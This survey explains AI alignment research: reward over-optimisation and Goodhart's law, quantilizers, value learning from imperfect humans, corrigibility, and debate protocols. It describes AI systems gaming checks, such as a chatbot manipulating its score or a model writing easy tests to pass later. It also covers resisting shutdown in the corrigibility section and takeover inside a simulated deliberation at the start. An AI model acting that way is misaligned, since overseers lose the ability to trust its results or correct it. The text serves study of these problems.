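The deliberation could also go wrong. The simulated person might go mad from isolation, or use the powerful computers to build something that takes over the simulation. Nobody watches the deliberation, so the failure would go unnoticed, and the resulting verdict would still count as correct under the definition. Even if the agent can't send anything into the simulation, it could influence the person inside if that person simulates the agent to predict what it will do. Christiano didn't consider the proposal an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. He claimed only that, as far as he knew, it was the first precisely specified goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences if a system pursued it without restrictions.

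### Why a stronger search can make a flawed goal dangerous

A limited agent doesn't reach the true optimum of its goal, and this can hide a mistake in the goal. Suppose one plan in 10,000 is harmful but gets a very high score because of a flaw in the goal. An agent that compares 10 plans and takes the highest-scoring one will choose a harmful plan about once in 1,000 attempts, so it has about a 90 percent chance of getting through 100 tests without choosing one. An agent that compares 100,000 plans will almost certainly choose a harmful one on its first attempt. The goal is the same in both cases, so tests on the weaker agent don't show that the goal is safe for the stronger one.

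Researchers often discuss this under the name of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes four forms of it, which tend to appear as optimisation gets stronger. They are easy to see in a program that scores the answers of a chatbot:

- Regressional: the score contains random errors, so the answer with the highest score is usually not as good as it looks.
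- Causal: informative answers tend to be long, so the program rewards length, but adding words doesn't make an answer more informative.
- Extremal: longer answers really are better up to a page, but the chatbot now writes fifty.
- Adversarial: the chatbot, or someone else, deliberately manipulates the score.

Random errors alone don't make further optimisation harmful. Suppose an answer's score is the sum of its quality and an independent error, both normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then on average 1 point better than average. Higher-scoring answers are still better on average, but by less than the difference in their scores. For optimisation to do harm, there must be another problem, such as higher scores no longer indicating higher quality among extreme answers.

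In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent that pursues a fixed goal about outcomes provably tends to cause a catastrophe. Simple or random behaviour is safe under the same conditions, so the danger comes from the agent's competence. They also find that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount both avoids catastrophe and leads to valuable outcomes. They say their results apply to any objective that today's AI industry produces. However, the theorem holds only under its stated conditions and for a fixed goal, so it doesn't rule out a safe agent whose designers correct its goal in time.

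### Measuring over-optimisation

Developers often train a language model with a *reward model*, a second network that learns from people's comparisons to predict which answer they would prefer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied how far one can safely optimise such a score. This required a very large number of judgements, so they replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. The gold model labelled 100,000 comparisons, of which they used 90,000 to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and measured the result with the gold model.

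One method was *best-of-n sampling*, in which the language model writes $n$ answers and the one with the highest proxy score is selected. The other was reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself. Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how far the new distribution of answers has moved from the original one. Picking the best of 1,000 answers gives a divergence of about 6, and picking the best of 60,000 gives about 10.

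As they optimised harder, the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy's score kept rising. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $d$ is the square root of the divergence, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. The score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting point at twice that distance. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, for example, the best choice is to sample about 150 answers, and the whole gain disappears at about 24 million. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

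Larger proxies did better, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its score peaked at nearly the same divergence. Using a larger language model therefore didn't make over-optimisation worse, though this comparison covers only two sizes. Penalising divergence during reinforcement learning had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early.

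The experiment leaves out the error that arises when people's judgements differ from what they really want. Its models were also too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and Gao and colleagues warn that their formulas might not hold for models that can.

Some newer training methods use people's comparisons directly, without a separate reward model, but this doesn't prevent over-optimisation. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4's judgements as the gold standard and found that the formula Gao's team used for reinforcement learning also fits these methods. Correcting for the length of answers didn't solve the problem, and may have made it worse.

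Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the number of comparisons. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and tested them on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 answers to each.

Their theory treats the quality of each answer as an independent draw from a normal distribution. A set of $M$ comparisons involves at most $2M$ answers and provides no information about the rest, so an agent can't expect to do better than to pick the best of those $2M$. The expected maximum of many normal draws grows very slowly. If every answer is relevant to every prompt, the upper limit on the gain is

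$$\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(1+2M)},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of quality. With 600 comparisons, this is about 3.8 standard deviations, and with 300,000 it is only about 5.2. The divergence that the data can support grows with the logarithm of $M$, so doubling it means squaring the number of comparisons, from 600 to 360,000.

The measured peaks fitted this pattern well. For the smallest proxy, the square root of $\log M$ explained 99.2 percent of the variation in the peak score, compared with 57.1 percent for $M$. But $\log M$ without the square root explained almost as much, 99.0 percent, and did slightly better than the square root when the researchers added noise to the labels. The data therefore clearly show that extra comparisons bring rapidly diminishing returns, but they are weaker evidence for the exact formula. The theorem also accounts for the  score's levelling off better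 than for its fall. It assumes an ideal proxy that correctly estimates an answer's average quality from the comparisons, so optimising it harder never does harm on average. A real proxy can give confident but wrong scores to answers outside its training data. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the law with human judges.

### Quantilizers

If strong optimisation exposes flaws in a goal, a designer can build an agent that optimises less. Jessica Taylor proposed one such agent, the *quantilizer*, in 2016. It starts from a *base distribution* of actions that the designer considers fairly safe, such as those a person might take. It ranks these actions by the agent's utility function and picks at random from the top fraction $q$.

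Suppose the base distribution contains 1,000 equally likely actions, one of which is a disaster that does 1 unit of harm, while the others do none. An action picked at random does 0.001 units of harm in expectation. With $q = 0.01$, the quantilizer picks uniformly at random from the ten actions with the highest utility. Even if the disaster is among them, the expected harm is 0.1 units. A maximiser takes the top action, so if the utility function ranks the disaster first, the maximiser does 1 unit of harm.

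The same limit holds for any base distribution. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) gives an exact definition of a quantilizer, under which no action's probability exceeds its base probability divided by $q$. Write $P(a)$ for the base probability of action $a$, $Q(a)$ for the quantilizer's probability of taking it, and $c(a)$ for its cost, which is never negative. Then

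$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \sum_a \frac{P(a)}{q}\,c(a) \;=\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a P(a)\,c(a).$$

The expected cost is therefore at most the base cost divided by $q$, which in the example is $0.001/0.01 = 0.1$. The designer doesn't have to know which actions are harmful or how the utility function is wrong. *Embedded Agency* compares this to taking a random apple from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. The apple we take is very likely safe, even if we can't be sure that any particular apple is good.

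Best-of-n sampling has a similar guarantee. An action can be chosen only if it is among the $n$ samples, so the chance of choosing it is at most $n$ times its base probability. The expected cost of the best of 100 answers is therefore also at most 100 times the base cost. In the example, the limit for the best of 60,000 answers is 60, which gives no protection because the worst possible cost is 1.

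A smaller $q$ makes the agent more effective but weakens the guarantee. If the utilities of the base actions are normally distributed, the top 10 percent are on average about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, and the top 1 percent about 2.67. At $q = 0.001$, the limit on the expected cost in the example reaches 1, so the guarantee disappears. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, studied quantilising agents whose reward signal may be wrong, but left open when such an agent could set its own threshold as it learns.

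The base distribution is harder to choose than $q$. It has to contain good actions often enough for the quantilizer to find them, and harmful ones rarely enough for the limit on expected cost to be useful. If only one action in a million in the base distribution would cure a disease, the quantilizer needs a $q$ of about one in a million to pick it reliably, and a base cost of 0.001 then gives a useless limit of 1,000. Quantilizers are therefore best suited to tasks that people sometimes do well already. The designer also has to know the base cost, which is hard to estimate when it depends on rare disasters. If the base distribution is a learned imitation of people that makes a dangerous action ten times too likely, the true limit on the expected cost from that action is ten times higher than the designer thinks.

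Repeated use weakens the guarantee too. If each of ten decisions carries an independent 10 percent chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 65 percent, compared with 1 percent for ten actions drawn from the base distribution. The guarantee is weaker still when harm depends on a combination of actions. Each decision can make an action up to 100 times as likely as in the base distribution, so ten decisions can make a particular sequence up to $10^{20}$ times as likely. The designer can prevent this by having the agent rank whole ten-step plans and pick one at random from the top 1 percent, so that no sequence becomes more than 100 times as likely. But under the base distribution, ten steps have about ten times the expected harm of one, so keeping expected harm within 0.1 now requires $q = 0.1$, which weakens optimisation.

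Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that limiting the amount of optimisation is unlikely to be worthwhile, because it reduces performance on every task, including those where the goal has no flaw. This objection is serious for a company whose competitors don't accept the same limits, but it is weaker when performance means the score on a flawed goal. In Gao's experiments, once the true result had peaked, a lower proxy score went with a better result.

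The same document describes limiting how far ahead an agent is trained to plan, rather than how hard it optimises. Suppose a model writes tests, then writes a program, and is rewarded if the program passes them. Ordinary training can teach it to write easy tests. Farquhar and colleagues (2025) instead trained models without reward for later outcomes, and had an overseer approve or reject each step. This can prevent tricks that take several steps, such as writing easy tests to pass them later. It works only if the overseer can tell a good test from an easy one when the model writes it.

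## Learning and checking human values with limited effort

A designer who can't write down a good goal could have the AI system learn one from what people do. This is difficult because people can't solve intractable planning problems either, so they don't always take the best action for their own goals. A system that assumed they did could wrongly conclude that someone who lost a game of chess wanted to lose.

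### One walk, several explanations

A walker comes to a fork where the left path climbs towards the summit at first but ends at a lake, and the right path goes downhill before leading to the summit. She goes left. She may want to reach the lake and have studied the map, or she may want to reach the summit and have looked only at the first stretch of each path. An assistant that gets her to the lake faster helps her only in the first case.

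Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how far this ambiguity goes. They describe a person by a pair $(p, R)$. The reward function $R$ gives the value of each action in each situation, and the planner $p$ turns a reward function into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour, $\pi = p(R)$. All of these pairs explain why the walker went left:

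| What she wants | How she plans |
|---|---|
| to reach the lake | well |
| to reach the summit | she looks only at the first stretch |
| to avoid the summit | she looks only at the first stretch and takes the path that seems worst |
| nothing | she goes left whatever she wants |
| to do exactly what she does | she does whatever she values most at that moment |

Watching her at other forks can distinguish the first two rows. For example, if a path to a lake starts by going downhill, a walker who wants to reach the lake and plans well will take it. But watching her choices can never distinguish the second row from the third, because reversing both the goal and the planner leaves every choice the same. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, and show that the problem remains.

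An observer who knows nothing about the planner can't even limit the damage much. Suppose an assistant has to choose between two actions, each worth between −1 and 1 to the person it is helping. Whichever action it picks, the other could have been better by 2, and if it tosses a coin, it may still lose 1 on average. In general, whatever the assistant does, there is some reward function for which its loss is at least half the largest possible loss.

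When too many explanations fit, the usual remedy is to prefer the simple ones, as Solomonoff induction does. Suppose the shortest program for the walker's behaviour takes a million bits. Any pair that explains her behaviour can be turned into a program for it by adding a few instructions that apply the planner to the goal, so no pair can be much shorter than a million bits. The pairs in the last two rows need only that million-bit program and a few more instructions, so they are among the shortest. A pair that most people would accept also has to record which of her choices were mistakes. If that takes 100 extra bits, the preference for simplicity makes this pair $2^{100}$ times less probable.

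Armstrong and Mindermann argue that those extra bits are needed but don't prove it. They point out that a full account of someone's biases contains many details, such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. The argument about the reversed pair is firmer, because reversing a goal and a planner takes only a few instructions in any ordinary programming language.

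Asking the walker what she wants doesn't avoid the problem, because her answer is behaviour too. The observer has to assume that such answers are usually sincere and well informed. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of assumption *normative* and infer that people share some, since they often agree about what others want. Their result allows human values to be learned, but only if designers supply an assumption that neither more data nor faster computers can replace.

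### Modelling the planner

One such assumption is that people try to reach their goals but can search only so far ahead. Many older methods assume instead that people make random slips. Suppose the left path has five junctions, and a walker who wants the summit has a 10 percent chance of a wrong turn at each. She has a 1 in 100,000 chance of reaching the lake. A walker who wants the lake gets there without a slip 59 percent of the time. If both goals were equally likely at the start, the observer favours the lake by about 59,000 to 1.

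Now suppose the observer thinks that 30 percent of summit-seekers plan too few steps ahead and follow the wrong path all the way to the lake, and that lake-seekers always reach it. When the walker arrives at the lake, the probability that she wanted to go there is only 77 percent. If she then turns round at once, which a summit-seeker there would do 90 percent of the time and a lake-seeker 5 percent, the probability that she wanted the summit rises to 84 percent.

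*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presents a program that reasons in this way. The program models a person as a planner who examines a limited number of states, follows a partial plan to the most promising one, and then plans again. The limit varies at random. For example, a planner with a 95 percent chance of continuing after each state, who stops at the second failure to continue, examines 38 states on average. The search is also noisy, so the planner usually but not always examines the most promising state next.

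The program keeps a set of guesses about the person's goal and current plan. After each observed step, it gives more weight to the guesses that fit and extends only the plans that have run out. This saves much computation, because an observer who assumes perfect planning must first find the best plan for every possible goal. In one puzzle, a player wants a blue gem behind two locked doors but uses the only key in hand on the first door. The program infers that the player wanted the blue gem, even though the plan can no longer succeed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that the program beat a standard method on a range of puzzles, often with orders of magnitude less computation.

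The program never considers the last three rows of the table, because it assumes that people search towards their goals. It also needs a list of possible goals and an exact description of how the world works, which are much easier to provide for a puzzle than for a person's life.

In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (2023), Athul Paul Jacob, Abhishek Gupta and Jacob Andreas also infer how much planning each person does. Many planning programs improve their answer step by step, so a researcher can run one once and record what it would do after each step. If a chess player finds wins in two moves but misses wins in three, the researcher can use the record to find which amount of search best fits that play. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas tested the method on maze routes, descriptions people gave to a partner, and human chess games. It predicted behaviour at least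 as well as models that treat mistakes as random slips, and the inferred amounts of planning were related to chess players' skill.

Learning the whole planner from data has worked less well. In 2019 Rohin Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate a biased planner while inferring its goals. This worked better than assuming the wrong bias, but the gain was smaller than the loss from replacing an exact planner with an approximate one. Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Anca Dragan showed in 2022 that a slightly wrong model of a person can, in the worst case, lead to arbitrarily large errors about what the person wants. Under further assumptions, the error grows only in proportion to the mistake in the model.

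### How much two parties have to say

A person and an AI system can also talk to each other. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, asks how much communication they need. He considers $N$ agents, some human and some artificial, and $M$ objectives. Each objective $f_j$ gives every possible state of a task a value between 0 and 1, and $D$ is the number of states. The agents start with different beliefs and different information. They announce their expected values, and each agent rules out the states that don't fit what it hears. They agree once

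$$\Pr\big(\,|E_i[f_j] - E_k[f_j]| \le \varepsilon\,\big) > 1-\delta$$

for every objective $j$ and every pair of agents $i$ and $k$. Here $E_i[f_j]$ is agent $i$'s expected value given everything it has learned, $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance, and $\delta$ is the accepted risk of failure.

Nayebi's lower bound is that some objectives require at least on the order of $MN^2\log(1/\varepsilon)$ bits, even if the agents are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power. His upper bound comes from a method that needs at most on the order of

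$$MN^2D + \frac{M^3N^7}{\varepsilon^2\delta^2}$$

messages. He concludes that nobody can feasibly encode "all human values" and that designers should aim at a small set.

The lower bound only weakly supports this conclusion. An earlier version of *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) proves it by giving each agent a private random number and making the objective depend on the sum. For two agents, this requires $\log_2\frac{1-\delta}{2\varepsilon}$ bits per objective, or about 5.6 bits for a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 and a 5 percent risk of failure $\delta$. A thousand objectives then take about 5,600 yes-or-no answers, which a person could give in 31 hours at 20 seconds each. A million objectives would take three and a half years without a break. The task becomes hopeless only if there are exponentially many objectives, such as a separate value for every combination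 of 50 facts.

The proof also uses unrelated objectives. If a person's thousand values follow from ten principles, the two parties may need to discuss only the principles. Nayebi recommends compressing objectives in this way.

The factor $N^2$ seems too large as well. The proof adds up the bits that each pair of agents needs, but one message can serve many pairs. In the proof's example, the agents could pass a running total round the group and then announce the result, so the number of bits would grow only slightly faster than $N$. This makes no difference when there is only one person and one AI system.

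The number of states matters far more. Fifty yes-or-no facts give about $10^{15}$ states, so Nayebi's method may need over $10^{15}$ messages for a single objective. He also proves a lower bound that grows in proportion to $D$,

$$MN^2\,\big(D\nu + \log(1/\varepsilon)\big),$$

where $\nu$ measures how far apart the agents' starting beliefs are. This bound covers methods in which the agents first construct a shared set of starting beliefs and each bit changes what they believe only gradually. Choosing fewer values doesn't avoid this cost, which arises even with one. Shared beliefs help much more. Nayebi cites Scott Aaronson's result that two agents who start with the same beliefs need a number of messages that doesn't depend on $D$ at all.

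Nayebi's method can take impractically long if the agents have limited computing power. In one example, the method takes about $10^{10^{13}}$ steps for two agents with the same starting beliefs and a tolerance of one half to agree on one objective while appearing to be perfect reasoners. A faster method may exist.

Nayebi calls his setting a best case because real people reason less well than his ideal agents, and he infers that practice can only be harder. But his lower bounds are about objectives chosen to be difficult, and human values may be more regular. He also advises designers to check the situations that matter most for safety instead of all situations. There, an assistant might not need to agree with people about values if it lets them stop it.

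### A small set of values for accepting correction

An AI system is *corrigible* if it accepts correction and shutdown. In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues listed five requirements. The system should shut down when asked, not prevent people from asking, not cause its own shutdown, build only successors that also obey, and otherwise pursue its ordinary goal. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proposes an agent with five separate scores, in order of priority:

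1. waiting for a person's approval before acting
2. keeping the off switch working
3. making only true statements
4. keeping future options open
5. doing the task well

The agent adds up the scores, weighted so that gains on lower-priority scores can't make up for violating a higher-priority one. Suppose the weights are 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1, the task score lies between −1 and 1, and any irreversible act lowers the fourth score by at least half a point. Acting without approval changes the first score from 1 to −1, which lowers the total by 20 points. The agent could gain at most 12 + 5 + 2 = 19 points on truthfulness, future options and the task, so it waits for approval.

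Nayebi proves that the chance of a violation in a single decision grows at most in proportion to the errors in the learned scores and in planning. With these weights, the chance is at most 1.6 percent if each kind of error is at most 0.001 points. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) had already constructed agents that meet all five requirements, although Nayebi describes his framework as the first that designers can implement. The 2019 paper also describes an agent that provably meets the requirements but is still less corrigible than we would like.

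The guarantee for many decisions holds only if the agent discounts future rewards heavily. Each safety margin has to exceed everything the agent could gain or lose later. The margin for the fourth score can't be larger than that score's weight, and the first three weights are all larger than the fourth. These conditions can all hold only if the discount factor is below 0.1, so a reward three steps away counts for less than a thousandth of an immediate one. With the weights above, the factor has to be below 0.009. A designer could count future rewards only for the task score and apply the other scores one step at a time, but the theorem doesn't cover such an agent.

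Nayebi also gives a condition under which the agent does more good than harm over many steps. The condition can't be met if the agent ever makes errors, because the worst safe step would have to be worth more than the best possible step. The condition for a single step is reasonable, but it assumes that the person switches the agent off whenever the available evidence suggests that acting is worse than stopping. Without that assumption, a corrigible agent may wait for the person to approve a terrible plan and then carry it out.

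A person who approves every action an agent takes can also run out of time. If the agent takes 10,000 actions a day and each approval takes ten seconds, a day's approvals take about 28 hours.

No program can determine for every agent whether it will ever break these rules. Over a limited number of steps, a fast randomised check can realistically find only fairly common failures, so Nayebi's claim that such a check can determine whether an agent will break the rules within those steps is too strong as stated. For example, an agent could set 100 switches by tossing coins and misbehave only if the setting meets a list of conditions. A fast check that detected every possibility of misbehaviour, however improbable, would then solve SAT.

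### Debate before a weaker judge

Corrigibility leaves the decision to a person who may not be able to tell a good plan from a bad one. In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue against each other before a human judge. The judge can't check the whole answer, but the debaters find the part that matters, which is small enough for the judge to check.

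Suppose a company has made 1,048,576 payments. One system claims that they total $80 million, and another disputes it. The first system must then state totals for the first and second halves of the list, which must add up to $80 million. If the overall total is false, at least one half-total is false too, so the second system picks a half whose total is false. They split the chosen half in the same way, and after 20 rounds only one payment is in dispute. The first system claims it was $75, but the receipt shows $57. The judge has checked 20 small sums and one receipt, and knows that the original claim was false.

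The same method works for any computation that uses limited memory. One system states what the memory contained halfway through, and the other chooses which half to dispute. Settling a dispute about a computation of $2^{100}$ steps takes only 100 rounds. With only one system to supply proofs, a judge with polynomial time can answer questions in NP. Irving and colleagues showed that with two debaters who play perfectly, the judge can answer every question in PSPACE.

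They also tried debate on pictures of handwritten digits. Each debater defended a different digit and revealed single pixels to a judge, a neural network that saw nothing else. The judge was right 59.4 percent of the time when it saw six random pixels and 88.9 percent of the time when the debaters chose the six pixels.

In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. Human judges were right 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent without the debate. Weaker models acting as judges were right 76 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent without it. The same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues found that debate helped model judges when the debaters had information the judges lacked, but results were mixed when everyone had the same information.

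### When the honest side can't find the mistake

Perfect play may require more computation than any debater has. The honest system can defend a true claim about a computation of $2^{100}$ steps only if it knows what the memory contained after $2^{99}$ of them. Refuting a false claim can be just as hard. Suppose a dishonest system claims that a certain 600-digit number is prime because no smaller number above 1 divides it. It splits the candidate divisors into two ranges and claims that neither contains a divisor. The honest system knows from a fast test that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't find a divisor. If the number is the product of two 300-digit primes, no known method is fast enough to find one of them. The honest system then has to guess which range to dispute, about 1,000 times in a row, and will almost certainly lose.

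Here the judge could run the fast test too, but most long arguments have no such shortcut. Beth Barnes and Christiano called this difficulty the problem of *obfuscated arguments* in 2020, after experiments with human debaters.

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras avoid this problem by limiting the questions to those that people could answer correctly themselves by a procedure with a polynomial number of steps, some of which call for human judgement. Suppose a company wants to know how many of 10,000 letters contain a threat. The honest system predicts how a person would judge each letter and writes everything down. If its opponent disputes one of these predictions, a person reads that letter. The honest system only has to follow the procedure, even if its opponent can do exponentially more computation.

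If different readers would judge a letter differently, the systems argue about the proportion who would find it threatening. The judge can only estimate this proportion from a sample, so the method works only if small errors in these estimates don't change the final answer much. Nayebi objects that the protocol also excludes problems that a system can solve efficiently but for which it can't write a short record that people could check. Choosing the best move in chess may be one such problem for a chess program.

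The same three researchers proposed *prover-estimator debate* in 2025. One system, the prover, divides its argument into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, only has to say how probable each claim is, without finding the false one. The prover then picks a claim and argues that the estimator's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, all of which have to be right, and the estimator expects about five mistakes but doesn't know where they are. It gives each step a probability of 99.5 percent, which makes the whole argument less than 1 percent probable if the mistakes are independent. If a dishonest prover doesn't know where the mistakes are either, it can't easily show that any of these probabilities is wrong.

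However, an honest prover would struggle to defend a correct argument of the same form, even though every step is certain, because the difference between 99.5 and 100 percent is too small for a debate about one step to settle. The theorem therefore assumes that the honest prover can find a *stable* argument, one whose conclusion hardly changes when the probabilities of its steps change slightly. An argument based on several independent pieces of evidence for the same conclusion can be stable, but a long chain of reasoning can't. Under this assumption, the honest prover needs about as much computing power as its opponent. It isn't known how many questions about human values have stable arguments.

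All of these protocols also need the judge to be right about the small steps. If a judge tends to believe whichever side sounds more confident, both systems will learn to sound confident. The judge's verdicts on these steps contain normative assumptions that we can't infer from behaviour. For example, if the last disputed point is whether the walker's left turn was a mistake, someone has to decide what counts as a mistake.
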